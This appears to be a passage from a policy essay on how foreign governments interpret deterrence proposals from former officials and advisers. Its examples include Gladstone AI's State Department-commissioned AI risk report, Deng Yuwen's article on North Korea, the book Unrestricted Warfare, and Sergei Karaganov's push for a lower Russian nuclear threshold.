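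No published experiment has tested how an author's career affects the way foreign officials read a deterrence proposal. The survey of Israeli parliamentarians by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues comes closest, but it dealt with signals from governments. Chinese newspaper commentary is a poor substitute because its writers also want to influence readers at home. A researcher could give former officials from several countries the same article with different author biographies, then ask how likely the American government was to act on the proposal and whom it would benefit. Asking these questions separately would show whether a former title adds credibility, suspicion or both. Chinese officials would be the most useful participants but also the hardest to recruit.

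Some advisers deal with the two audiences by leaving things unsaid. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira introduced Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, as credible partly because they had built relationships with senior government decision-makers. When Shapira asked whether the United States should have bombs ready for datacenters that go rogue, Jeremie Harris replied that "certain things don't have to be said". An adviser who keeps a threat private avoids alarming the other side but cannot help make the threat common knowledge.

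### Proposals that governments disowned or used

Gladstone's best-known work also shows how a government can pay for a proposal without endorsing it. The State Department commissioned the firm's 2024 assessment of catastrophic AI risk, which proposed making it illegal to train AI models using more than a certain amount of computing power. According to a notice in the document, its contents did not reflect the views of the department or the government. A foreign reader could learn from the contract that officials wanted advice on the subject, but not whether they agreed with the advice.

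Governments sometimes go beyond a disclaimer and punish the writer. In February 2013, Deng Yuwen, deputy editor of a journal published by the Chinese Communist Party's main school for officials, argued in the *Financial Times* that China should abandon North Korea. Because of his position, some foreign readers wondered whether Beijing was testing a new policy. Deng later told a South Korean newspaper that the journal had suspended him after the foreign ministry complained. The suspension was better evidence of Chinese policy than the article, because punishing an editor is a more serious step than printing a disclaimer. But his position had already misled readers who took it as a sign of official approval.

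Americans have made the same mistake about Chinese military writers. In 1999, two Chinese air force colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, published *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book about how a weaker country might use computer attacks, finance and other unconventional means against a stronger one. An American publisher reissued it in 2002 with the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*. As serving officers, the colonels were closer to their government than Stokes was to his, but their book was not an official plan.

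The Russian political scientist Sergei Karaganov, a former Kremlin adviser, came closer to seeing a government adopt his proposal. In June 2023 he argued that Russia should lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons and, if necessary, strike targets in Europe to make the West stop supporting Ukraine. Other Russian experts publicly disagreed. When he raised the matter with Vladimir Putin that October, Putin said he saw no need to change Russia's nuclear doctrine. In June 2024 Karaganov moderated Putin's main session at the St Petersburg economic forum and pressed him on it again. The choice of moderator gave the idea prominence while leaving Putin free to reject it.

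In November 2024, Putin approved a revised doctrine that lowered the stated threshold for nuclear use, including by treating an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear power supported it. Karaganov may have made the change easier by letting the Kremlin see how people at home and abroad reacted. But Putin signed the doctrine days after the United States allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia, which gave him a reason unrelated to Karaganov. He also stopped well short of the strikes Karaganov had recommended. Washington said it saw no reason to change its nuclear posture, even though the threat now came from a leader who could carry it out.
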